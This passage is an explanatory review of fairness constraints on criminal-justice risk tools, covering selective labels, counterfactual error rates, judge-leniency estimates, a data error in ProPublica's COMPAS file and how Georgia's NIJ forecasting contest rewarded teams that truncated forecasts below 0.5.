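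*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* argues more broadly that critics who say fairness constraints make COMPAS less accurate are measuring how well it predicts rearrest, and that the constraints need not make it worse at predicting reoffending. The objection is sound, because an extra error in predicting arrest may be a correct prediction of offending. Showing that a constraint improves predictions of offending is much harder because, as the article notes, there are no reliable data on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested.

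Another approach is to model the bias directly. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) describes a method in which the developer uses a network of probabilities to specify how the recorded labels or features came to differ from the true ones. The developer then trains the model to predict the true labels. This method can handle mistakes that an equal opportunity constraint cannot. It depends on the developer's account of the bias being right, but that account is written down, so others can dispute it.

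### Errors in the recorded group

The protected attribute can also be wrong. Bao and colleagues cite a study in which the race that officers recorded was inconsistent for everyone except people they designated as Black. The COMPAS files list Hispanic as a race instead of an ethnicity and have no category for Pacific Islanders.

Random mistakes in the group records make groups look more alike than they are. If a fifth of each invented group were recorded in the wrong group, regardless of prediction or outcome, the gap in false positive rates would appear to be 11.6 points instead of 19.7. Post-processing would then correct too little. This is the intuition behind Awasthi and colleagues' theorem that, under their two conditions, mistakes in the group records cannot make post-processing widen a gap. Post-processing also changes fewer predictions when the records contain such mistakes, so it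 usually adds fewer errors.

Awasthi and colleagues tested this on a survey of 1,885 people's drug use, with gender as the protected attribute. They guessed each person's gender from two personality scores and used the guesses to calculate the adjustment. The guesses were wrong 40 per cent of the time. For a model predicting amphetamine use, the gap between men and women fell from 8.5 to 7.6 points among users and from 10.6 to 6.5 among non-users. The model's error rate rose from 31.7 to 33.9 per cent, and to 35.2 per cent when they used the true genders instead. For cannabis, one of the two gaps widened slightly, and they attribute this to the small sample.

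The results were worse when errors in the recorded group were related to the prediction. In a test on American income records, Awasthi and colleagues changed the recorded group only for people whose income the model had predicted wrongly. Even a moderate number of changes sharply widened the gap between groups. Something similar could happen in a court if officers guess a person's race partly from the neighbourhood or the charge, and the risk score depends on the same facts.

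The theorem also assumes that the agency knows each person's true group when it makes the decision, and that only the older records contain mistakes. An employer can often ask applicants their group, but a court that takes race from a police file is likely to use the same wrong entry in both the older records and the new decision. In the invented example, an unflagged member of group 1 whose file wrongly lists group 2 would face a 19 per cent chance of a random flag instead of no chance.

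## When outcomes are seen only for people who were released

When a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have been arrested again or missed a court date if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because an earlier decision determines whose outcomes, or labels, the records contain. Lenders have the same problem, since they never find out whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. An agency that tests a risk tool on past cases can therefore calculate error rates only for people whom judges released, although it will use the tool on all defendants.

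A tool can have equal false positive rates among released people but unequal rates overall. Suppose that Northside and Southside each have 1,000 defendants who would not reoffend if released. Judges detain 300 of them in Northside and 100 in Southside. In both places the tool flags 20 per cent of those released and 80 per cent of those detained, because it relies on much the same facts as the judges. Overall, it flags 38 per cent of the 1,000 in Northside and 26 per cent in Southside.

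| Defendants who would not reoffend | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Released, with a flag | 140 of 700 | 180 of 900 |
| Detained, with a flag | 240 of 300 | 80 of 100 |
| False positive rate among released people | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate among everyone | 38% | 26% |

An auditor who saw outcomes only for released defendants would conclude that the tool satisfies equal opportunity. The auditor could count how many detained people the tool flags, but could not tell which of them would have stayed out of trouble if released. The 12-point gap comes entirely from the judges' earlier decisions, and it disadvantages the neighbourhood they treated more harshly.

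### Residual unfairness

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, gave this problem its name. Residual unfairness is the gap that remains in the whole population after someone has equalized the error rates in the available records. For each group, let u(t) be the full false positive rate at threshold t minus the rate in the records. If a rule has equal recorded rates, the gap between the full rates is

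u₁(t₁) − u₂(t₂),

where t₁ and t₂ are the two groups' thresholds. The records understate the rate by 18 points in Northside and by 6 in Southside, which leaves the gap of 12.

Kallus and Zhou proved that residual unfairness falls on group 1 under either of two conditions:

- **Strong condition.** At every threshold, the records understate group 1's rate or get it right, and overstate group 2's rate or get it right, with an error somewhere. No rule that equalizes the recorded rates then favours group 1, and at least one harms it. If both errors occur at every threshold, every such rule harms group 1 unless it flags everyone or nobody.
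- **Weak condition.** Within some range of thresholds, u₁ is larger than u₂, whichever two thresholds in the range one compares. Every rule that equalizes the recorded rates and has both thresholds in that range then harms group 1.

The strong condition rarely fits bail. Judges who try to release the safest defendants leave riskier-looking people in jail in every group, so the records understate both rates. The weak condition can still hold if judges are stricter with one group and release only its safest-looking members. Strictness alone is not enough, because if Northside's judges had picked the 300 by lottery, the released defendants would be a representative sample and the recorded rate would be correct.

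An agency can correct the rates if it knows how likely each person was to enter the records. Suppose Northside's judges released 37 per cent of the people the tool would flag and 90 per cent of the others, whether or not they would reoffend. The agency can count each released person with a flag 2.7 times (1 divided by 0.37) and each one without a flag 1.1 times. The 140 flagged and 560 unflagged people with no new arrest then count as about 380 and 620, so the false positive rate is 38 per cent.

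This reweighting works only if, among people with the same recorded facts, release is unrelated to whether they would reoffend. Statisticians call such data "missing at random". *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes another approach, in which the decision-maker fills in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions and then measures the gap. A model trained on released people can also make wrong predictions if judges detained the others for reasons missing from the file.

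Kallus and Zhou tried reweighting on records of stop, question and frisk, a New York City policy under which police stopped and searched pedestrians. They trained a model to predict whether a search for a weapon would find one, and imagined that police would use it to choose whom to stop. They then equalized the error rates among recorded stops and estimated the resulting rates across the city's population. The table gives the share of innocent people whom the police would target.

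| | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Every group, among recorded stops | 11% | 14% |
| White, city-wide | 11% | 15% |
| Black, city-wide | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic, city-wide | 15% | 19% |
| White Hispanic, city-wide | 20% | 22% |
| Other, city-wide | 16% | 17% |

Under both rules, white people have the lowest rate, although the rates among recorded stops are equal. The sizes of the gaps are much less certain than their direction. The records include only people whom police stopped, so Kallus and Zhou used census data to correct for precinct and race. They assumed that the people stopped were otherwise typical of their precinct and racial group. This assumption is hard to believe for features such as the officer's reasons for suspicion.

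### When the decision changes the outcome

Some data sets contain outcomes for people whom a court detained, because most of them eventually leave jail. But these outcomes show what people did after detention, which may differ from what they would have done if the court had released them instead. A risk tool is supposed to predict what will happen without detention, because the judge wants to know that when deciding.

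Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, therefore replace the recorded outcome Y with Y⁰, the outcome that would follow if the agency did not intervene. A predictor satisfies counterfactual equalized odds if

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y⁰ = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2, Y⁰ = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

The false positive rate is now the share flagged among people who would not reoffend if released, including those whom the court detained.

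They show why this matters with an imaginary school district that assigns tutors to pupils at risk of failing. In the minority group, 60 per cent of the pupils who would fail without a tutor already have one, compared with 40 per cent in the majority. In both groups, a new tool flags 80 per cent of the pupils who failed and 10 per cent of those who passed, so it satisfies equalized odds on recorded results.

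Suppose that tutoring works for half the pupils who need it and receive it. Of every 100 minority pupils who would fail without a tutor, 30 then pass and 70 fail. The tool flags 3 of those who pass and 56 of those who fail, for a total of 59. Of every 100 comparable majority pupils, 20 pass, and the tool flags 66. The tool misses more of the minority pupils because more of them were tutored successfully, and the records count those pupils as not needing a tutor. If tutoring always worked, the tool would flag only 38 of the 100 minority pupils, and a district that followed it would tutor fewer of them than the 60 it tutored before.

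Nobody observes Y⁰ for people who received the intervention, so Mishler and colleagues have to make three assumptions. In the case of detention they are:

1. **Consistency.** A released person's recorded outcome is their Y⁰, and one person's detention does not affect what another person does.
2. **Positivity.** Everyone has some chance of release, whatever their recorded facts.
3. **Ignorability.** Among people with the same group, recorded facts and flag, detention is unrelated to Y⁰.

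Ignorability is essentially the missing-at-random assumption. The recorded facts can include ones that the tool does not use, so an agency could make the assumption more plausible by collecting extra information once, for a study.

Their estimator combines a prediction of the outcome with reweighting:

1. Split the past cases into two halves.
2. On the first half, train one model to predict the outcome of released people, μ₀, and another to predict the probability of detention, π.
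3. For each person in the second half, calculate φ = μ₀ + [(1 − D) / (1 − π)] × (Y − μ₀), where D is 1 if the court detained the person and 0 if it released them.
4. Estimate each group's false positive rate by adding up 1 − φ over its flagged members and dividing by the same sum over all its members. The false negative rate is the sum of φ over unflagged members divided by the sum over all members.
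5. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the results.

For a detained person, φ is the prediction μ₀. For a released person, φ also includes a correction for the prediction's error, and this correction is larger when release was less likely. For example, if people have a predicted risk of 40 per cent and an even chance of detention, a released person's φ is 1.6 after a new arrest and −0.4 otherwise. Neither value is a possible probability, but if 40 per cent of the released people have a new arrest, their average φ is 0.4, which equals the predicted risk.

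The method is called doubly robust because its error depends on the product of the errors in the two models, so a good model of either outcomes or detention can make up for a weaker model of the other. The method does not correct the bias that arises if ignorability fails. The agency puts the estimated rates into the same kind of linear program that Hardt and colleagues used, with a tolerance for the gap between groups in each rate.

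Mishler and colleagues tested this on the COMPAS records of 5,278 Black and white defendants. The files had no data on who was released before trial, so they treated anyone who left jail within three days of arrest as released. They allowed each error rate to differ by up to 5 percentage points between the two groups.

| | Original flags | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, Black defendants | 43% | 39% |
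| False positive rate, white defendants | 24% | 42% |
| False negative rate, Black defendants | 30% | 36% |
| False negative rate, white defendants | 53% | 41% |
| All errors | 36% | 39% |

The adjustment closes most of both gaps, but mainly by randomly flagging 23 per cent of the white defendants who had not been flagged. False positives fall by 4 points for Black defendants and rise by 18 for white defendants, so this is largely levelling down. The original false positive rates are within 2 points of those ProPublica found without correction. This is weak evidence that detention made little difference, because the correction used only sex, age band, number of prior crimes and whether the charge was a felony. Mishler and colleagues decline to draw strong conclusions about COMPAS.

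Their second test used over 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The intervention is an investigation, and the outcome is another referral within six months. Ignorability is more plausible here because each call has more than 1,000 features. Positivity was a problem because staff were almost certain to investigate about a fifth of the calls, so the researchers excluded those calls.

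The tool's error rates for Black and white families were already similar, and the adjustment changed little as long as the two kinds of error had similar weights. The adjusted tool flagged almost nobody when a false positive counted more than 1.5 times as much as a false negative, and it flagged everyone when a false negative counted more than twice as much as a false positive. Post-processing a yes-or-no flag therefore still has this weakness after the outcomes are corrected, and Mishler and colleagues recommend constrained training where no tool exists yet.

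### What lenient judges reveal

In court, ignorability is doubtful because judges learn things at the hearing that are not recorded in the data. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, avoid the assumption by using differences in leniency between judges. They studied 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, decided by 268 judges. The city rotates judges through courtrooms and shifts, so among defendants who appear at the same court in the same period, chance largely determines who gets a lenient judge. Defendants' characteristics did not significantly predict their judge's leniency, although the result for Black defendants was close to significant.

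If a judge released everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would equal the rate for all defendants if released, because cases are assigned to judges by chance. Misconduct here means missing a court date or being arrested again, so the biases of both labels remain. No judge releases everyone, but some release at least 85 per cent of defendants. Arnold and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, fitted a curve for each race, and extended each curve to a release rate of 100 per cent.

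The main estimates of misconduct risk were 34.6 per cent for white defendants and 43.6 per cent for Black defendants. Other curves gave 32 to 34 per cent and 39 to 40 per cent. These estimates depend on extending the curves correctly. Without a curve, the risk could be anywhere from 20.4 to 43.7 per cent for white defendants and from 23.1 to 53.6 per cent for Black defendants. The lowest figures apply if none of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, and the highest apply if all of them would have.

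With these estimates, Arnold and colleagues could compare defendants who had the same potential for misconduct. Judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants at the same courts and times. About two-thirds of that gap, 4.2 points, remained between defendants with the same potential. If white defendants' risk was 34.6 per cent, Black defendants' risk would have to be 51.6 per cent for the remaining gap to disappear, which is near the highest value the data allow. The decisions that produced New York's records were therefore probably unequal in the way Kallus and Zhou warn about.

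The same approach can recover an algorithm's error rates. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, trained a model on released New York defendants, without race as an input, and set its threshold to recommend release for 73 per cent of all defendants, the city's actual rate. For each race they needed two missing numbers. One is μ, the share of defendants who would commit misconduct if released. The other is ρ, the share who would commit misconduct and whom the algorithm would release. If r is the share of the group whom the algorithm would release, then

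release rate among those who would commit misconduct = ρ / μ

release rate among those who would not = (r − ρ) / (1 − μ).

They estimated ρ by extending curves across judges, as before, and got 22.6 per cent for white defendants and 21.3 per cent for Black defendants. The algorithm would therefore release 65 per cent of the white defendants who would commit misconduct and 49 per cent of the Black defendants who would. Among defendants who would not, the false positive rates work out to about 15 per cent for white defendants and 17 per cent for Black defendants, a difference that could be due to chance. Averaged over everyone, the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct was 7.9 percentage points.

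Equal opportunity in detention concerns only people who would not commit misconduct, so it would detect little wrong with this algorithm. Arnold and colleagues see this as a reason to check both error rates. When they calculated the gap from released defendants alone, it was only 1.2 points smaller than the corrected figure. Selective labels thus caused much less distortion in New York than in Northside, perhaps because New York's judges released most defendants of both races.

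### Building a constrained predictor from corrected rates

μ, ρ and the share of each group that the algorithm flags are enough to calculate all eight counts that post-processing requires. An agency with enough judges could therefore apply Hardt and colleagues' linear program as if it had seen everyone's outcome.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, a draft of a paper that appeared in 2025 as *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, use the judges to correct the features instead. They consider risk scores that add up weighted features, as many pretrial tools do. For feature k, let βₖ be its weight and Γₖ the average difference between Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The average gap in scores between such defendants is then

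gap = Σₖ Γₖ × βₖ.

Suppose that Black defendants are 10 percentage points more likely to have a prior felony conviction than white defendants with the same potential, and that a conviction adds 8 points to the score. This feature then contributes 0.8 points to the gap. To remove this contribution, the developer subtracts the difference, Γₖ (here 0.1), from the feature for every Black defendant and trains the model on the corrected features. The developer can calculate Γₖ from certain averages across all defendants, estimated by extending curves across judges, without knowing any individual's potential.

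In New York, a conventional model trained on released defendants scored Black defendants 2.5 points higher than white defendants with the same potential. The new model removed this gap and had a 12.1 per cent lower mean squared error, the average squared difference between score and outcome. Arnold and colleagues call this a rare "free lunch", although the lower error came from correcting for selective labels. That correction alone reduced the error by about 12.5 per cent and barely changed the gap. Removing the gap then slightly increased the error. Imposing the constraint during training and adjusting the finished scores gave similar accuracy.

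This constraint is weaker than equalized odds. It makes scores equal on average, so a gap among people who would commit misconduct could cancel an opposite gap among people who would not. Equal average scores also don't guarantee equal error rates at a threshold. But when Arnold and colleagues turned the scores into release recommendations, the gaps stayed fairly small. Like post-processing, the method requires knowing each defendant's race at the time of the decision.

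It also requires many judges, some of them very lenient, and nearly random assignment of cases, which a small county is unlikely to have. In a further test, Arnold and colleagues built their fair models from released defendants alone and found only small gaps that could be due to chance, which might be somewhat reassuring for such a county. But this test was also in New York, where selective labels had little effect on the measured gap, and the result might not hold where judges detain many more people.

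More recently, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study what an agency can conclude without knowing why judges released some people and not others. They test whether an existing algorithm could be one whose accuracy or fairness cannot be improved without a sacrifice elsewhere. If the algorithm fails the test, they construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. They have not yet applied the method to real data. The guarantee is for fairness measured by demographic parity, which an agency can check without any outcomes. For other fairness measures, they return to assuming that outcomes are missing at random.

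## Results on criminal justice records

Much of the published evidence on equal error rates in criminal justice comes from a single county, Broward County. ProPublica released the county's records, which it had used in its 2016 investigation of COMPAS, and researchers have compared methods on them ever since. The full file covers 11,757 people whom the county scored in 2013 and 2014, about 69 per cent of them on the day they entered jail or the day after. For each person, ProPublica collected records of arrests, jail stays and prison terms up to the end of March 2016.

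### An error in the two-year file

Researchers usually work with a smaller file of 7,214 people, which shows who had a new arrest within two years of the score. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, the economist Matias Barenstein found that ProPublica had built this file incorrectly. Because the records stop at the end of March 2016, nobody scored after 1 April 2014 had a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica left these people out if they had no new arrest but kept them if they had one, so the file contains 998 people scored after that date, all with a new arrest. Without them, the two-year rearrest rate falls from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent.

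| | Black, as published | Black, corrected | White, as published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 3,139 | 2,454 | 2,132 |
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
| Share of flagged people with a new arrest | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

The mistake cannot affect the false positive rate, which is calculated only from people with no new arrest. It barely changed the false negative rate, because COMPAS had flagged 62 per cent of the extra people and 63 per cent of the other people with a new arrest.

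ProPublica's main finding still holds after the correction. Northpointe's defence becomes slightly weaker, because the racial gap in the share of flagged people with a new arrest grows from 4 to 6 percentage points. In the corrected file, most flagged white defendants had no new arrest. Barenstein notes that both Northpointe and Flores and colleagues missed the error when they replied to ProPublica. The error affects any measurement of calibration or predictive parity on the published file, but it has little effect on comparisons of error rates.

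### The case against COMPAS as a benchmark

A benchmark is a data set on which many researchers test their methods to compare results. Bao and colleagues argue that the COMPAS records are unsuitable as a benchmark because researchers who use them this way treat the labels as true and a smaller gap as progress in the real world. Besides the problems with arrest labels and recorded race, Bao and colleagues point out that the two-year follow-up often continues after the original case has closed. A court deciding whether to release someone before trial wants to know what that person will do before the trial ends, but the COMPAS file counts even an arrest a year after the case closed as a failure.

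The features also have faults. One COMPAS question asks whether there is much crime in the person's neighbourhood, and the answer can depend on what people regard as crime and whom they associate with it. Records of past arrests reflect local policing. Bao and colleagues cite Sandra Mayson's experience as a public defender in New Orleans, where three past arrests indicated little about a Black man except that he lived in the city, but indicated something serious about a white man. Whoever prepares a dataset must also decide whether to count old convictions for conduct that is now legal. Researchers who download the dataset adopt these decisions, often without knowing about them.

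Better data would still not show what happens in court, because people decide how to use the scores. Bao and colleagues cite research that found that the predicted chance of rearrest for "high-risk" defendants ranged from 10 to 42 per cent, depending on the tool. Judges can also ignore a tool's recommendation, and some studies suggest that they do so more often for Black defendants.

This is a strong objection to any paper that presents a smaller gap on the COMPAS file as evidence that courts would treat people more fairly, but a weaker one to using the file to study how a constraint changes a predictor. Finding that equalizing one rate widens another gap is useful even when the label is arrest instead of offending, though the gap may widen by a different amount in another county.

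### What the constraints cost in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that group-specific thresholds reduce public safety, as they define it, and then produced the best-known estimates of the loss. They used records of 3,377 Black and white defendants, labelled by whether they were arrested for a new violent crime within two years. They trained their own model, which did not use race, because COMPAS was not designed specifically for Broward County. Given a random defendant with a violent rearrest and a random defendant without one, their model scores the first higher 75 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for COMPAS.

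Corbett-Davies and colleagues compared rules that each had to detain 30 per cent of defendants, the share to whom COMPAS gives a medium or high score. They set the thresholds on a random 70 per cent of the records, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over 100 such splits. Under a single threshold, the court would detain 39 per cent of Black defendants and 18 per cent of white defendants. Among people with no violent rearrest, it would detain 31 per cent of Black defendants and 14 per cent of white defendants. The table shows the downsides of removing these and similar gaps.

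| Constraint | Share of detainees whom a single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Of every 1,000 defendants, 300 go to jail with or without a constraint. Equalizing false positive rates, as equal opportunity requires here, replaces 42 of those 300 with defendants of lower estimated risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues call the 42 replacements "low risk", which means only that they fall below the single threshold used without the constraint, and some may be just below it.

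The 7 per cent increase is relative to the crimes that released defendants would commit without the constraint. If a tenth of the 700 people released under a single threshold were rearrested for a violent crime, the constraint would raise the number from 70 to about 75. Whether equal false positive rates justify five more violent crimes per 1,000 defendants is a moral question, but the number is easier to judge than the percentage.

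The estimates probably also contain ProPublica's mistake. Corbett-Davies and colleagues included anyone with a violent rearrest within two years, but included other people only if they had spent two years out of custody. The same kind of rule let the 998 extra people into ProPublica's main file, and Barenstein says that its file on violent crime has the same fault. The sample would then contain too many people with a violent rearrest, though it is unclear whether this makes the 7 per cent too high or too low. Repeating the split 100 times doesn't correct this, because every split draws on the same defendants. The theorem gives a reason to expect some loss in any county where the single threshold leaves a gap, but the size of the loss has been estimated here for only one county.

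### Post-processing a score from the same records

More recent results suggest that the loss of accuracy is small. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) trained a small neural network on 30 per cent of the COMPAS records, used 35 per cent to adjust its decisions and tested it on the remaining 35 per cent. They repeated this with 50 random seeds and averaged the results. They used any new arrest as the label and aimed to keep each constrained gap between the races within 5 percentage points.

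The researchers tested an existing post-processing method by Xian and Zhao, with either equalized odds or demographic parity as the goal. They also tested their own new method, which aims for demographic parity, equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates and predictive parity all at once.

| | No adjustment | Equalized odds | Demographic parity | Four criteria at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
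| Accuracy | 68% | 67% | 67% | 61% |
| Gap in true positive rates | 27 points | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 19 points | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Gap in share flagged | 28 points | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Gap in share of flagged people with a new arrest | 7 points | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Gap in share of unflagged people with a new arrest | 3 points | 8 | 9 | 15 |

Aiming for equalized odds closed two-thirds of the gap in true positive rates and about four-fifths of the gap in false positive rates, while accuracy fell by only 1 point. It also doubled the gap in predictive parity, as we would expect from Chouldechova's identity. Oddly, aiming for demographic parity brought the error rates closer together than aiming for equalized odds did. The difference is not much larger than the normal variation between runs, so it may mean little.

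Predictive parity is a condition on a ratio, which a linear program cannot handle directly. In their own method, Jiang and Dobriban therefore fix a target, such as 60 per cent, for the share of flagged people with a new arrest. This turns the condition into a linear limit on each group's true and false positive rates. They solve the linear program for many targets and keep the best solution. The software then randomizes between thresholds, and sometimes ignores the score altogether, to reach the chosen rates.

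The method kept all four gaps close to the 5-point limit, but accuracy fell to 61 per cent. Predicting no new arrest for everybody in ProPublica's two-year file would be right 55 per cent of the time, so the model lost about half of its advantage over that rule. The method did not constrain the share of unflagged people who had a new arrest, and the difference between the races in that share rose from 3 points to 15. Even when Jiang and Dobriban used the test data to choose the best rule, which no agency could do, accuracy reached only 62 per cent.

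The same pattern appeared in census data on income, with five groups. Imposing equalized odds lowered accuracy by 1 point, cut the largest gap in true positive rates from 24 to 6 points, and widened the gap in predictive parity from 23 to 33 points. Meeting the four criteria together lowered accuracy by 10 points. It therefore seems to be fairly generally true that post-processing a score can remove most of the gap in error rates with a small loss of accuracy, and that it makes predictive parity worse when base rates differ.

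A loss of 1 point in accuracy is compatible with a 7 per cent increase in violent crime. When the number of detainees stays fixed, each extra crime by a released defendant means one more false negative and one more false positive. Five extra crimes per 1,000 defendants therefore mean ten extra errors, or 1 percentage point. The studies used different labels and models, so the close match is partly luck. The comparison does show that when crimes are rare, an increase in crime can look small if it is measured by accuracy.

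### The Georgia contest

A public contest in 2021 tested a constraint on false positives with data from outside Broward County. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, invited entrants to predict which people on parole in Georgia would be arrested again, and more than 70 teams took part. *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge* (White, Applegarth and colleagues, 2022) describes the data, which covered over 25,000 people who left prison between 2013 and 2015. Entrants received the outcomes of about 18,000 of them and had to forecast the outcomes of the other 7,807. The contest had separate rounds for the first, second and third years on parole.

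The file included only Black and white people, because the Institute removed the few people from other groups to protect their identities. Unlike in Broward County, the two base rates were close. In the first year, 31.0 per cent of Black people and 28.2 per cent of white people in the training data had a new arrest. In the second year, the rates among those who remained were almost identical, at 25.7 per cent. Everyone in the Georgia file had served time in prison, which may have made the groups more alike than people who have just been arrested. Because the base rates were close, the conflict between equal error rates and predictive parity should be much milder here.

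The Institute gave some prizes for accuracy alone and others for accuracy and fairness together. It chose the false positive rate for the second set because a wrong "high-risk" label can lead to excessive supervision, which research has linked to worse outcomes and which takes staff time away from people who need it. The score was

(1 − Brier score) × (1 − |FPR for Black people − FPR for white people|).

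The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a rearrest and 0 otherwise. A forecast of 0.5 or more counted as a prediction of rearrest. The entry with the highest score won.

With this formula, the easiest way to remove the gap is to predict that nobody will be rearrested. Suppose an entry has a Brier score of 0.19 and a gap of 2 points, so it scores 0.81 × 0.98 = 0.794. Suppose also that it correctly gives a tenth of the people a 60 per cent risk and everyone else a risk below 50 per cent. If the entrant lowers each 0.6 to 0.4999, the expected squared error for those people rises by about 0.1², or 0.01, so the Brier score rises by only 0.001. Nobody is now predicted to be rearrested, so both false positive rates are zero and the entry's score rises to 0.809.

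Entrants noticed this, and Wheeler explains in *Prelim results for NIJ Recidivism Challenge* that it led his team, MCHawks, to lower every forecast to below 0.5. MCHawks won more than any other team in the small-team category. It had also tried building the fairness condition into training, but found that this only added noise. In a later article, *An Open Source Replication of a Winning Recidivism Prediction Model* (2022), the team calls its own fairness solution "trivial".

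Other winners probably did the same. White and colleagues report that 15 of the 30 winning entries for fairness had no gap between the two groups' false positive rates. Two groups of different sizes are very unlikely to have exactly the same false positive rate unless both rates are zero. The winners' penalties were so small that the National Institute of Justice suggested fairness had improved along with accuracy, but the rule that a forecast below 0.5 could never count against an entry is a simpler explanation.

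The fairness score rewarded accurate prediction little, as the Institute's own baseline models show. One of them assigned everyone the average risk in the training data, so it received no penalty. For men in the first year, that forecast would have scored 0.785. An entry as accurate as the fourth-placed small team's, but with the average penalty for men, would have scored only 0.793.

### Proper methods against the trick

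Mohler and Porter (2021), in *A note on the multiplicative fairness score in the NIJ recidivism forecasting challenge*, tested whether proper fairness methods could beat this trick. They trained models to predict a new arrest in the first year, using 9,000 of the 18,028 people whose outcomes the Institute had released, and tested the models on the rest.

The comparison included ordinary linear and logistic regression, regression that weighted each race equally, separate regressions for each race, and gradient boosting. One method added a penalty during training for any difference between the races in the average forecast for people with no new arrest. Another used a general optimization program to maximize the contest's score directly. Two methods changed the forecasts after they were made. "Shrinkage" lowered the forecasts of Black people above the cutoff, because Black people had the higher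 false positive rate, and "truncation" put every forecast below the cutoff.

All the models had almost the same Brier score, 0.192 or 0.193. Their fairness scores ranged from 0.787 to 0.808, and truncation did as well as or better than the more sophisticated methods. Mohler and Porter tried cutoffs of 0.3 and 0.7 and found that the choice of method mattered less as the cutoff moved further from the base rate of 29.8 per cent. A cutoff far above the base rate flags few people and therefore produces few false positives in either group.

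Their contest entry allows a rough comparison, because they truncated the forecasts for women but not for men. In the three rounds, they placed first, third and second for fairness among women, and never reached the top five for men. The contests for women and men differed in other ways, but the placings fit the results of their tests.

Mohler and Porter point out that truncation is useless to a parole agency, which needs to know who is at high risk so that it can offer them more support. Under truncation, a person with an 80 per cent risk gets the same forecast as one with a 50 per cent risk. The method makes false positive rates exactly equal by failing to identify the people for whom the agency wanted a prediction.

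### Scoring rules that would prevent it

Wheeler proposes replacing the product with a sum, in which a lower total is better:

Brier score + λ × gap in false positive rates.

The organizer chooses λ, the weight on fairness. This makes the trade-off clearer, but it does not prevent the trick by itself. Multiplying out the contest's formula gives

1 − Brier score − (1 − Brier score) × gap,

so the contest already worked much like Wheeler's sum, with λ at about 0.81. In the example, truncation removes a gap of 0.02 and adds 0.001 to the Brier score, so it pays whenever λ is above 0.05. With a smaller λ, a 2-point gap would cost an entrant less than 0.001, and hardly anyone would try to reduce it.

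Wheeler also thinks balancing false negatives would make more sense in criminal justice. That wouldn't help here either, because a predictor that flags nobody has a false negative rate of 100 per cent in both groups and also satisfies equalized odds.

Truncation would worsen the Brier score more if the cutoff were lower. If 40 per cent of the people had a risk of 45 per cent and the cutoff were 0.3, moving all their predictions just below it would add 0.009 to the Brier score, nine times as much as before. However, a 2-point gap lowers the score under the contest's formula by about 0.016, so truncation that closed such a gap would still raise that score.

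A more reliable solution is to require every entry to flag the same share of people, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues did when they set the share at 30 per cent. Entrants could then reduce the gap only by changing whom they flag. An organizer could also measure the difference in average forecasts between Black and white people with no new arrest, which Mohler and Porter penalized in training. Truncation would reduce that difference slightly but not eliminate it. For a tool that an agency might use, Mohler and Porter recommend examining accuracy and both error rates across a range of cutoffs, because a single number can leave out too much.

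### How much of a gap is chance

A measured gap in error rates always includes some chance variation, because it comes from a limited number of people. If f₁ and f₂ are the two groups' false positive rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people with no new arrest, the standard error of the gap is

√[f₁(1 − f₁)/n₁ + f₂(1 − f₂)/n₂].

The gap of 21 points for the original COMPAS flags has a standard error of 1.6 points. A margin of two standard errors either way, or about 3 points, covers most chance variation, so the gap is far too large to be due to sampling.

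The small gaps that remain after an adjustment are harder to interpret. A test set with 35 per cent of ProPublica's two-year file has roughly 630 Black and 520 white defendants with no new arrest. If the true false positive rate were 30 per cent in both groups, the standard error of the gap between them would be 2.7 points. Researchers usually report the size of a gap and ignore its direction, so chance differences don't cancel out when they average over many runs. Even a predictor with equal true rates would show an average gap of about 2 points. Much of the 3 or 4 points left in Jiang and Dobriban's results could therefore be noise.

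Averages can also hide how much a method's results vary between runs. One older method in Jiang and Dobriban's comparison had average gaps of only 4 to 6 points on the four criteria, but the standard deviations across runs were 16 to 19 points. The method's accuracy was 50 per cent. An agency trains its tool once and gets the result of a single run, so the spread matters as much as the average.

Chance affected the Georgia contest as well. The first-year test data included 950 women, and about 260 of the Black women and 480 of the white women had no new arrest. If an entry wrongly flagged 3 per cent of each group on average, the standard error of the gap between the groups would be 1.3 points. The average penalty among penalized entries was 1.6 points. Some teams may have lost a prize because two or three women's scores happened to fall on the wrong side of the 0.5 threshold.

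In *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, Joshi (2025) tested whether gaps in the Georgia data were larger than chance would produce. He divided the records into 250 parts and trained four types of model 250 times, leaving out a different part for testing each time. He then compared the 250 results for Black people with the 250 for white people.

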